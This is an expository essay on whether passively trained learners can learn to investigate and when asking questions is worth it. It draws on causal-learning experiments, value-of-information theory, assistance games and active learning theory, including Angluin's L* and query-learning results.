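To find out whether a passive learner can do more than recite, researchers have to test it on a causal relation left out of its training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in 2023, asking whether an agent could learn to perform new experiments successfully by reading about earlier ones.

They expected that passive training could be enough because a learner can copy how an expert investigates. Suppose an expert studies every unfamiliar system by the same routine, changing each variable in turn and watching the others. This routine is easy to copy because it never varies, though it isn't the most efficient way to find the causal structure. A learner that copies it will get all the information it needs about a new system, even one unlike any in its training. The learner must also learn how the expert uses such information to reach a goal, and passive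 data can teach that too.

The systems in the main experiment were networks of five variables, A to E, in which some variables raised or lowered others. A program generated a new network for each episode, with different connections, strengths and amounts of random noise. In each of the first five steps, the agent could explore by setting one variable to 4 or −4 and seeing what happened to the rest. It was then told which variable to maximize, and its reward was the value that variable reached.

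The agent took no actions during training. It saw records of an expert program that explored each network and then made the best possible move. From these it learned to predict the expert's next action, much as language models learn to predict text.

D never affected E in the training networks, either directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated because something else affected both. In the test networks, E depended mainly on D. The agent therefore had to experiment to discover a connection it had never encountered, then use it when told to maximize E. Its design did not treat the variables as interchangeable. Each had its own fixed place in the input and its own actions, so what the agent learned about A and E did not automatically carry over to D and E.

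The agent earned close to the maximum reward on these networks. Simple shortcuts might have earned much of that reward too, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of several shortcuts. Suppose setting A to 4 raises E slightly and setting D to 4 lowers E sharply. One shortcut is to repeat the action that produced the highest value of E, which means setting A to 4 again. A better one is to find the action that changed E most and reverse it if the change was downward, which means setting D to −4. The agent's choices were significantly closer to the best possible ones than to those of either shortcut, or of two others that relied on correlations.

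Pearl also told Mackenzie that a system trained by reinforcement learning on games such as chess cannot infer anything about a move it hasn't tried. Lampinen and colleagues' agent set each variable only once while exploring, to either 4 or −4, so the best final move was sometimes one it had not yet made in that network. Choosing that move meant inferring the effect of an untried action, although the inference was easy because the agent only had to reverse a sign.

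In follow-up tests, the agent did worse on new networks when its training data was less varied. The original data contained 1,277 different patterns of connection. With 428 patterns, the agent still coped with new networks to some extent. With 195, it did poorly, and its test performance suggested that it was memorizing the training networks.

Experts don't usually test everything, so Lampinen and colleagues also ran a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The agent learned to do the same for combinations of variables that it had never seen an expert examine, testing each marked variable once and ignoring the rest. That shows flexibility, but with the cue, the agent didn't have to work out which variables were worth testing, which is often the hardest part of designing an experiment.

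### A language model with four examples

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only by predicting text. It played a game in which one hidden property (color, shape or texture) determined which object would earn a reward. The model first saw three identical objects, such as three white striped squares. It changed one property of one object, such as by turning a square pink, and found out whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it was shown three new objects, one with a unique color, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture, and had to pick the one that would earn a reward.

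The prompt contained four complete example games in which the secret property was always one of two, say color or shape. The model then had to play a game in which the secret was a third property. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations of the results or written-out reasoning, and it was most reliable when they included both. Its weights did not change, so this was in-context learning by a model whose training had been entirely passive. The result also counts against Pearl's prediction that such a model could not transfer what it had learned to a new case with the same structure.

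The model had a lot of help, though. Lampinen and colleagues wrote ten candidate prompts for each condition and used the one that worked best on games with the two familiar properties. The examples always tested color, then shape, then texture. When the examples instead stopped as soon as they found the answer, none of them tested texture, and the model did drastically worse on games where texture was the new property. Chinchilla could follow a routine for experimenting and draw the right conclusion from the results, but this is weak evidence that it could choose experiments for what they would reveal, which Amayuelas and colleagues require of a curious agent.

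A separate experiment shows why explanations can matter so much. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on records in which the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture. Nobody could tell from the rewards which property counted, just as nobody could tell from the hospital table whether the drug helped. But the agents also learned to predict a sentence explaining each reward. When the unique color, shape and texture later belonged to different objects, the agents chose by the property their explanations had described, such as shape or texture.

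So language can supply what the data lack, as the reply to Pearl requires, but it can also mislead. The rewards were consistent with every explanation, so the agents adopted whichever one their trainers had provided. An agent that could run one experiment on a differently shaped object could have checked that explanation.

### What the record must contain

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. The causal networks they used were small and had no feedback loops, which many real systems have. For example, a fall in prices can cause selling that makes prices fall further. The agents also had few possible experiments to choose from, and the researchers had designed the agents' inputs and actions to fit the problem. It remains open whether the same kind of training would work in messier settings.

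The training data also came from an expert whose experiments the learner could see. Lampinen and colleagues discuss work by Ortega and colleagues on what can go wrong when the expert knows something the learner can't see. For example, a learner might be trained to imitate recordings of people opening one of two boxes to find a prize. The people always open the right box because someone told them beforehand where the prize was. The learner concludes that the prize is in whichever box one reaches for, so it will reach for a box at random and expect to find the prize there. Watching more of these recordings won't teach it to look for clues, because the people in them never needed any.

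Only some text records the questions and tests that led to an answer. A programmer's account of tracking down a bug may describe each change she tried and what it did. A textbook diagnosis may list all the relevant symptoms at the start and omit the questions that revealed them. The case for passive training depends on there being enough text like the programmer's account.

### What the result refutes

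The experiments show that a system can learn to ask well without asking during training. The five-variable agent never chose an action in training, yet it later experimented on new networks and used a connection that had been excluded from its training data. The claim that intelligence requires asking during training therefore needs a different argument. The agent was not generally intelligent, since it could only solve small puzzles of one type. The experiments also do not show that inquiry is unnecessary, because the expert program had intervened in every episode that the agent learned from.

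A passively trained system must still ask questions during use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the exploration phase, in both training and testing, with one in which the agent could only watch the network's natural behavior, the agent did much worse, though still better than with no information. A system facing a causal structure that nobody has described needs the results of interventions on it.

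Even when a system needs experimental results, another experimenter could supply them. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ke and colleagues, who trained a model to infer causal structures from data that included interventions. Such a model might not need to test a new causal network if somebody had already tested it and published the results. A system therefore most clearly needs to ask questions during use when it is the first to investigate something, or when nobody will tell it what others have found.

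### Why newer models do not settle it

Lampinen and colleagues expected that models given further training in an active setting would generally develop more robust strategies for dealing with causes. They never claimed that passive training was as good as active training. Researchers have since combined the two in several ways.

*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes a method in which separate "scout" agents explore unfamiliar tasks, such as solving a Rubik's Cube. The researchers convert the recorded moves into dialogues and train a language model to imitate them as a warm-up. The dialogues contain no reasoning, so the model learns only from the scouts' actions and their results. This learning is passive, but it is meant to teach the model how particular tasks work, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could investigate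 structures it had never seen.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts from a small pretrained language model because so much of its training text contains causal claims, which should help it guess roughly what affects what. The model proposes four interventions at a time. The method tests each one on a copy of the program that is learning about the system, measures how much the copy's errors fall, and uses the comparison to train the language model to propose better experiments. The model's first guesses come from passive training, and they improve with the results of its own proposals.

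A theoretical paper, *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), compares imitation from a fixed set of expert answers with imitation in which the expert scores the student's own answers. One familiar argument for the second method is that small errors accumulate when a student strays from the expert's path into situations the examples never covered. The paper identifies another advantage when the student cannot copy the expert exactly. Such a student has to compromise somewhere, and having the expert score its answers directs the training toward what it actually produces. Passive imitation may therefore fall short for a weak student even if the expert answers are excellent.

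Models in use in 2026 can write software, run it, read the error messages and try again. Pretraining, in which they learn by reading, is still the largest stage of their training, but developers also have them practice through extensive reinforcement learning. Their success could come from the reading, the practice or both, so it doesn't prove that reading is enough.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a machine and four objects, two of which could switch the machine on. Under one rule either of those two objects was enough, and under the other both were needed. The models chose which objects to test and then had to name the two objects and the rule. Each model had 24 attempts under each rule. When both objects were needed, GPT-5 succeeded 22 times, deepseek-reasoner 8 times and deepseek-chat once. When either was enough, they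 succeeded 24, 24 and 11 times.

GPT-5 and deepseek-reasoner are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, and developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen this behavior. That training may explain their lead, but so may the extra computation they do before each decision, and the gap between the two models on the harder rule shows that other differences matter a great deal. We can't treat deepseek-chat as a passively trained model either, because developers normally use some reinforcement learning on chat models too. So neither its failures nor GPT-5's successes are evidence about whether passive training is enough.

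Pearl proposes a different test in his interview with The Peterman Post. He would give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it could work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models could not do this without access to articles on the internet. If he means that the system should be trained without such articles, the test would remove the reports of experiments that the case for passive training depends on. Human scientists would also struggle without the writings of earlier scientists.

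A better test would compare one pretrained model before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions would investigate the same unfamiliar causal systems, with the same worked examples in the prompt and the same amount of computation per decision. If the earlier version did about as well, reinforcement learning would mostly have brought out an ability the model had acquired by reading. Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla after pretraining alone, but did not test a version of it that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

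## The view that asking is only a means

A system that has learned to investigate, whether from books or from practice, still has to decide when to do so. If asking is only a means, an intelligent system should ask when it lacks an answer, can get it, and expects the answer to be worth the effort of getting it. Otherwise it should act on what it already has. On this view, a machine that checks every detail with its user makes the same kind of mistake as one that never checks anything.

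Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, gives the view a precise form. The expected utility of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The value of information is then a difference:

value of information = expected utility of deciding after the answer − expected utility of deciding now

Suppose a program is writing a report for a user who wants either format A or format B, and the program puts the probability of A at 0.7. The right format has a utility of 10 and the wrong one 0. If the program decides now, it should pick A, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks first and the user answers truthfully, it will get the format right, for a utility of 10. The answer therefore raises expected utility by 3, and if using the user's time and patience lowers it by 1, the program should ask.

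If the program is 95% sure of A, deciding now is worth 9.5 and an answer would add only 0.5. It should decide without asking and accept a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. But if the right format were worth 100, an answer would add 5 at the same level of confidence and the program should ask, so its uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether it should ask.

Unreliable answers are worth less. Suppose the program again gives A a probability of 0.7, and the user mixes up the names of the formats 20% of the time. If the program follows the reply, it will be right 80% of the time, so the answer is worth 1, just enough to justify asking. If the user mixes them up 30% of the time, following the reply does no better than ignoring it and choosing A, so the answer is worth nothing.

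### Informative questions that change nothing

That last reply still has an expected information gain of about 0.1 bits, but it never shifts the program's probabilities far enough to make B the better choice.

The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the user will read the report on either Monday or Tuesday, with equal probability, and the program will finish it today either way. Asking about the day yields 1 bit but has no value, because the program will do the same thing whatever the answer. Asking about the format yields only 0.88 bits but is worth 3, so a program that chose its questions by information gain would ask the less valuable question.

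Value of information can also mislead a program that looks only one question ahead. Suppose two managers each prefer format A or B, independently and with equal probability, and the report should be in A if they agree and in B if they don't. Learning one manager's preference leaves the right format at 50–50, so each question seems worthless. The two answers together are worth 5, well above the combined penalty of 2 for asking both questions.

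Robots that learn what people want have to choose which questions to ask and when, since every question takes up someone's attention. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) presents a method in which a robot asks a person which of two actions is better. The robot chooses what to ask and when by the expected value of the answer. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) reports that a different way of choosing questions outperformed information gain in a synthetic environment, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

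### When answers are free

The program sometimes stayed silent because asking carried a penalty. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by taking free information before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also reached it in a note he never published.

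The proof works because a reasoner who has heard the answer can still do what she would have done without it. She picks the best act for each possible answer, so on average she does at least as well as if she had picked one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. A government that chooses the best tax system for each state will do at least as well overall as one that imposes a single system on every state.

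Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out the assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, and what the reasoner learns is true.
- The possible answers form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any situation she considers possible.
- She updates by conditionalizing, which means that her new probability for a claim is her old probability for it given what she has learned.
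- She chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow add that looking must not affect the events that determine whether the reasoner's choice succeeds. She must also know beforehand that she will update properly. If a model does worse when it is free to ask, as some of Li and colleagues' did, it isn't asking or using the answers as an ideal reasoner would, so its result doesn't refute the theorem.

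She expects to gain, rather than just break even, only if an answer she might get would make another choice better than her original one. Under the theorem, then, she may ask any free question, but she has a reason to ask only those that could change her decision.

Even a true answer can leave the person who asked worse off. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so he plans to stay in. He then learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes out, finds that it is windy and gets 6 instead of 8. It was still sensible to find out whether it was raining, because the expected value of doing so was about 9.3, compared with 8 for deciding without the information. He had a 2/3 chance of learning that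 it wasn't raining, which would let him expect 10 from going out, and a 1/3 chance of learning that it was, in which case he would stay in and get 8.

Ahmed and Salow give a case in which the theorem may fail. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, and a person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet on odd or a bet on even, and either returns a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and buys neither bet. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the bet on odd and also loses. She can work all this out beforehand, so she would do better not to look.

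The philosopher Wheeler says Bayesians usually think that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve some hidden burden of learning. That doesn't explain the clock, where glancing imposes no burden. The theorem doesn't apply there because the possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition. Philosophers dispute whether evidence ever works like this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obviously no.

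Curiosity with no practical purpose is a more common problem for the view. An astronomer may want to know whether a distant star has planets even though nothing she will do depends on the answer, so by the formula the answer is worth nothing. Pettigrew describes Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, which replaces the value of decisions with the accuracy of beliefs. Gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy that an ideal reasoner expects her beliefs to have, and often raises it. If accuracy is one of the astronomer's goals, her question is still a means to that goal, even if it doesn't help her make any decision.

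### Asking without a drive to ask

If asking is only a means, engineers should be able to build a machine that asks questions without being rewarded for asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how this could work, using a model from a family now called assistance games.

A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal. The human knows the goal, but the robot knows only which goals are possible and how probable each one is, and it learns more by watching the human. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the designers set neither teaching nor learning as an objective. A robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, because knowing would help it make better coffee for the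 human.

In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a robot makes paperclips and staples for a human. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose every value of θ is equally likely. Making 90 of one item is then worth 45 on average, while 50 of each is always worth 50, so without more information the robot makes 50 of each. If it could first ask for θ, it would make 90 paperclips when θ is above 5/9, 90 staples when θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. This would be worth about 67.8 on average, or 17.8 more than making 50 of each. The robot will therefore ask whenever asking reduces her reward by less than 17.8, only because it is trying to maximize that reward.

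In the original game the robot can't ask, but the human first makes two items while it watches. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that θ was below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to give the robot information it couldn't ask for.

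These results describe what the best possible players would do, but it is hard to build a robot that plays well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because larger ones require an accurate model of how people behave. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) has since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same two players repeat many times. But assistance games already show that a machine doesn't need a separate drive to ask if it is uncertain about a goal it is trying to serve.

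### Questions not worth pursuing

An inquiry can be pointless even when its answer would be valuable. The philosopher Arianna Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, proposes that inquiry into a question is permissible only if it isn't rational to be sure that inquiring will bring no improvement. Improvement can mean finding the answer, understanding the subject better or discovering a mistake. In one of her cases, a woman with migraines spends hours studying her own brain scans, which she has no idea how to read. She might reasonably have hoped at first to notice something, but once it is clear that she can't interpret the images, she should stop. Considering the value of information leads to the same conclusion, because looking at the scans for longer won't reveal her diagnosis, however much it matters to her.

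Falbo's condition is only a minimum. An inquiry that meets it may still be too dangerous, slow or expensive, which a value-of-information calculation can take into account. The inquiry may also be morally wrong, as when someone reads a friend's diary out of curiosity. A decision theorist could count the betrayal as a harm, but then reading the diary would be justified if it were useful enough. Anyone who thinks friends have a right to privacy would rule out reading it before calculating anything.

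### Where new questions come from

All these calculations begin with a list of possibilities. The report-writing program's list contained formats A and B, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot starts with a set of possible goals. In Pettigrew's account, a reasoner has probabilities only for the possibilities she already entertains. Suppose the user would rather have a phone call than a report, but a phone call isn't on the program's list. The program can't calculate the value of asking about it, and updating on answers about formats won't help, because that only moves probability among the listed possibilities. Ahmed and Salow mention work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that failures of imagination can also make Good's theorem fail.

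The objection is that this view explains how to choose among questions but not how anyone comes up with a new one, which may be the harder part of inquiry.

One reply is to reserve some probability for "something else". Say the program gives format A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and anything else 0.1, and can produce whatever the user names. Asking "Do you want A?" raises its chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.9, since it will choose B after a no. Asking "What format do you want?" raises it to 1, because the user can also name a format the program hasn't listed. The program can therefore calculate the value of an open question without being able to predict the answer. But it has to guess how likely and how valuable the unknown possibilities are, and it needs someone who can name them. A patient with an undiscovered disease, for example, can't tell the doctor what it is.

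A second reply is that some other process can supply the possibilities. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) built a program in which a language model does this. Given a patient with headaches, the model lists features of the case that would narrow down the answer, such as whether the trigger pattern is acute, chronic or episodic. It also writes questions about these features and estimates how likely each reply is. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. If the remaining questions can't reduce the program's uncertainty enough in the rounds left, the language model adds a new feature and more questions.

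Adding a feature makes the program more uncertain at first, so the step would count as a loss if it were judged by information gain alone. Echarghaoui and colleagues instead value a new feature by how much it would reveal about the final answer. In a test on 140 medical cases, the program got 67.9% right when it could add features and 58.6% when it could not. The evidence is modest, because each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. The program also writes new questions about existing features in the same step, which may account for some of the gain. The cases were multiple-choice, so the program could add new features but not new diagnoses. The new features came from a model trained on other people's writing, so the program may only have recovered questions that doctors already ask.

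Falbo's work suggests that new questions can also come from the failure of old ones. She imagines someone who wonders why Bertrand Russell gave up smoking and considers his health, his wife's objections and the effect on his philosophy. None of these can be right, because Russell never gave it up. The possible answers don't form a partition, so Good's theorem doesn't apply, but the inquirer can still learn that she was mistaken and ask something better. Falbo makes the same point about Johann Becher, who proposed in 1667 that burning releases a substance later called phlogiston. The substance doesn't exist, but Falbo argues that it was still reasonable to ask why burning released it. This explains how inquiry can lead from a bad question to a better one, but not where the first question comes from or which confused questions are worth pursuing.

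The scale of value raises a similar difficulty. In an assistance game it comes from the human, who knows what she wants from the start. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that inferring people's preferences from their choices can fail when they are still finding out what they want. Its model has a robot help such a person, but still assumes that she receives rewards she can learn from. Making accuracy the goal doesn't supply a scale either, because a belief about the number of bricks in a wall can be as accurate as one about the cause of a disease. Something else has to make one question matter more than the other, especially for a system that chooses what to investigate.

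A defender of the view can accept this objection and still hold that asking is only a means. Thinking of a possibility that nobody has listed takes imagination and may well be part of intelligence, but a mathematician can do it without asking anyone anything. The objection therefore shows that the value of information doesn't fully explain how an intelligent system inquires. It doesn't show that asking is itself part of being intelligent.

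## What a learner gains in theory by choosing its questions

If asking is only a means, its importance depends on how well a learner does without it. Choosing its data might let a learner discover things it could never learn from data it didn't choose, or might only let it discover them sooner. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs, has exact answers for simple problems, and the reduction in data needed ranges from enormous to almost none.

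### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a chemical turns a liquid red above a certain dose, somewhere between 0 and 1 gram, and a learner must find this cut-off to within 0.001 grams. A passive learner receives random doses, each labeled "red" or "clear". The cut-off lies between the largest clear dose and the smallest red one, so the learner guesses the middle of this gap. But the gap shrinks only when a random dose falls inside it, which becomes rarer as the gap narrows. The guess is off by 0.001 grams on average after about 500 doses, and the learner needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance of coming that close.

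A learner that picks the doses can use binary search. It tests 0.5 grams, then 0.25 if the liquid turned red or 0.75 if it stayed clear, and so on. Every answer halves the gap, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of a gram. Twenty answers are enough for a precision of a millionth of a gram, while the passive learner needs about 1.5 million. In general, for an allowed error of ε, the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and the number of chosen labels in proportion to log(1/ε).

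The learner can get this saving without making up its own doses. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes a version in which the learner collects many unlabeled examples, puts them in order, and asks only about the ones that binary search picks out. It needs about as many examples as before but far fewer labels, which matters when a dermatologist has to supply them.

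### Finding something rare

Now suppose the liquid turns red only within one window of doses, 0.001 grams wide, and the learner knows only that this window is one of 1,000 side by side. Each test that leaves the liquid clear rules out just one window. The learner has to test about half of them for an even chance of finding the right one, and Dasgupta concludes that active learning "doesn't help at all" with such targets.

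Expected information gain explains the difference. With 1,000 candidates for either the cut-off or the window, the learner starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty. The best first question about the cut-off yields 1 bit, but any first question about the window yields only about 0.011 bits.

A wide window is much easier to find. If it covers a tenth of the range, it takes about ten random tests to hit it, and two binary searches of about ten steps each will then locate its edges. How many tests the learner saves therefore depends on the window's width, which it doesn't know when it starts.

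Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2012) proves a theorem that seems to conflict with Dasgupta's example. If the labels contain no errors, one can convert any passive learning method into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target. The theorem covers every type of rule with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules of that type can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is one for cut-offs and two for windows.

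The two results are compatible because Dasgupta narrows the window as the tolerated error shrinks, while Hanneke keeps the window the same. Suppose a learner wants to locate the edges of a 0.001-gram window to within a millionth of a gram. Choosing its doses hardly speeds up the search for the window, which can take up to 1,000 tests. Once the learner has found the window, it needs only about 20 more tests to locate both edges, whereas a passive learner would need around a million random doses.

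Hanneke and Yang worked out in 2015 when a saving as large as binary search's is possible for every target. Their result, which Wang and Dughmi (2026) restate in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, assumes that labels are free of error and that the learner picks from a supply of existing examples. The result uses stars. A star has a central rule and, for each of several points, another rule that disagrees with the central one only at that point. The star number is the largest number of points a star can have.

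For windows, the central rule can be "never red", and each narrow window differs from it at a single dose. Because windows can be arbitrarily narrow, there is no limit to the number of such doses, and the star number is infinite. For cut-offs it is only two, because moving the cut-off up relabels the nearest red dose first, and moving it down relabels the nearest clear dose first. A learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels if the star number is finite, and at least on the order of 1/ε for the hardest targets if it is infinite. Wang and Dughmi remark that relatively few types of rule have a finite star number, so binary search is an unusually favorable case.

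### Making up questions

A learner that can ask about any point, not just the examples it has, can sometimes avoid this limit. In another of Dasgupta's problems, all the examples lie on a circle, and a straight line separates the positive ones from the negative ones. If the line cuts off only a tiny arc, finding that arc is as hard as finding the narrow window, because each label rules out only one short stretch of the circle.

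But suppose the learner can draw a square around the circle and ask about its corners. Any line that crosses the square leaves at least one corner on each side of the line, so four questions show which two edges it crosses. A binary search along each of those edges finds the crossing points, which determine the line and the arc it cuts off. Wang and Dughmi report that for straight lines in a plane, made-up questions reduce the labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), however the examples are distributed. Made-up questions don't help with the narrow window, because every dose outside it gives the same answer.

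Made-up questions have practical problems too. Wang and Dughmi acknowledge that such questions may be unnatural or hard to interpret. For example, a program might send the dermatologist a picture that blends a mole with a rash and has no correct label. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) notes that when examples follow a bell-shaped distribution, even an exponentially small amount of noise could make questions about points far from the typical ones useless.

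### When answers can be wrong

Noise also weakens binary search. Suppose the learner has narrowed the cut-off to two possibilities, and each answer favors the correct one only 51% of the time. Asking is then like tossing a slightly biased coin to find out which side it favors, and the learner needs about 6,800 independent answers to be right 95% of the time. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar argument for decision stumps, which are cut-offs on a single feature. It shows that any active learner needs, in the worst case, on the order of 1/ε² labels to find a stump whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best one.

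*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) gives the most general comparison now available. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume any of its rules is perfect and tries only to do nearly as well as the best one. Hanneke proves that, for every type of rule, choosing questions reduces the leading term in the number of labels needed to a fraction proportional to the best rule's error rate. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the active learner needs something like a twentieth of the labels, up to a constant factor. Earlier general analyses guaranteed an improvement only for some types of rule, because they contained an extra factor that could cancel the saving.

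The leading term dominates only when the learner needs high precision, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving for rough answers. The saving is also in labels, not computing time. Even a twentieth of the labels can be a large number, because halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the leading term for both learners. Choosing always helps when no rule is perfect, but the guaranteed saving is much smaller than the one binary search achieves with perfect answers.

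### Learning how a machine works

Choosing questions can save computation as well as labels. The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed this with L*, an algorithm that learns finite automata. These are machines with a limited number of internal states, and each input can move them from one state to another.

Take a lock with two buttons, A and B, which opens whenever the last two presses were A and then B. The learner doesn't know this rule. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, allows it two kinds of query:

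- In a membership query, the learner names a sequence of presses and the teacher replies whether the lock is open after it.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton. The teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, a sequence for which it is wrong.

The learner first asks about pressing nothing, pressing A and pressing B. The lock is shut in all three cases, so the learner has no reason to think there is more than one state, and it proposes a machine that never opens. The teacher answers with the counterexample AB.

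The learner now adds A and AB to the sequences it is tracking and asks what happens when it extends each by one more press. The lock is shut after AA, ABA and ABB. The learner had wrongly treated pressing nothing and pressing A as the same state because both leave the lock shut, but pressing B opens the lock after an A and doesn't open it at the start. The learner therefore adds a second column to its table, which records whether one more B would open the lock.

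| Presses so far | Open now? | Open after one more B? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A | No | Yes |
| AB | Yes | No |
| B | No | No |
| AA | No | Yes |
| ABA | No | Yes |
| ABB | No | No |

The rows contain only three patterns, so the learner proposes a machine with three states. The table shows how the machine moves between them. For example, pressing A when the lock is open gives the sequence ABA. This has the same pattern as A, so the machine goes into the state it is in after a single A. The teacher confirms that this machine is correct. The learner needed the answers for 11 sequences and made two proposals.

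L* works for any finite automaton, and the number of queries grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. But it relies on a very capable teacher. If a lock opens only after one secret sequence of 20 presses, a learner with only membership queries may have to try more than a million sequences to find it. With an equivalence query, the learner can propose a lock that never opens, and the teacher has to reveal the code as a counterexample.

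A learner without such a teacher can check its proposal against random sequences. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares this kind of sampling with equivalence queries. If the proposal is wrong about more than 1% of sequences, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing the error. The learner would probably never discover the secret code, but its belief that the lock never opens would be right for all but about one in a million sequences of that length.

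### Learning the same machine from random examples

Suppose now that the learner can't ask questions and receives only random sequences, each labeled "open" or "shut". These can still contain enough information. For a two-button machine with 100 states, about 100,000 sequences give the learner a 95% chance of finding a machine that is wrong at most 1% of the time. It can do this by finding any 100-state machine that fits all the examples, but there are about 10^430 candidates to search.

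Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* gives a reason to think that no shortcut works in general. It proves that a fast method for learning all finite automata from examples would break well-known public-key cryptosystems. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore produce unlimited training data by encrypting messages and pairing each with its encrypted version. If he could train a program on these pairs to decrypt new messages, he would break the system.

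The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so letting the learner use a neural network or another kind of program instead of an automaton doesn't help. It depends on the cryptosystems being secure, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the hardest machines and the least favorable distributions of examples, so many machines may be easy to learn.

L* quickly finds a machine that is probably almost correct when it has both random examples and membership queries. No known method can do this quickly in general from random examples alone. The examples contain enough information, so the only obstacle is the computation needed to use it, but for the hardest machines that is more than any learner could do.

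### When the data contain only positive examples

Sometimes a learner that can ask questions can learn types of rule that it could not learn from any amount of random data. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on learning introduced a model in which the learner sees only positive examples of a rule but may make membership queries, which ask whether a case it chooses fits the rule. The rule it produces may leave out a small share of the positive cases but must not include any negative ones. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) prove in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that membership queries change which types of rule can be learned at all in this model. They describe this as rare, since queries usually change only how much data or computation the learner needs.

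Straight-line boundaries are one of their cases. Suppose every point on one side of a line is positive, and all the examples come from a circle that lies entirely on that side. However many points on the circle the learner has seen, a line could still separate any unseen point from all the seen ones. The learner must not include a point that could be negative, so it has to leave out every unseen point on the circle.

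The learner can solve this problem by asking questions. It can draw a triangle around the circle and ask about the three corners. If all three are positive, so is everything inside the triangle, because a straight line can't cut into a triangle without cutting off a corner. If any corner is negative, the learner needs to ask more questions, and Hanneke and colleagues give a method that requires relatively few in any number of dimensions.

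Queries don't make every type of rule learnable, though. Suppose every point is positive except perhaps one among infinitely many. A learner that must never call a negative point positive fails here even with queries, because it has no way to find the exception. If it were allowed an occasional false positive, it could call everything positive and almost always be right.

Hanneke and colleagues compare Valiant's model to the training of generative models, which usually uses valid text but has no standard source of invalid text. A false positive corresponds to a hallucination, a plausible but wrong output. The comparison is loose, because a language model's training text also contains corrections and explanations of why something is false, which work somewhat like negative examples. But it suggests why more correct text might not be enough to teach a model to distinguish correct text from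 incorrect text.

### A teacher who knows the answer

Every passive learner discussed so far receives random data. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study what happens when a helpful teacher picks the examples instead. They use the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples the teacher needs to single out any rule of a given type.

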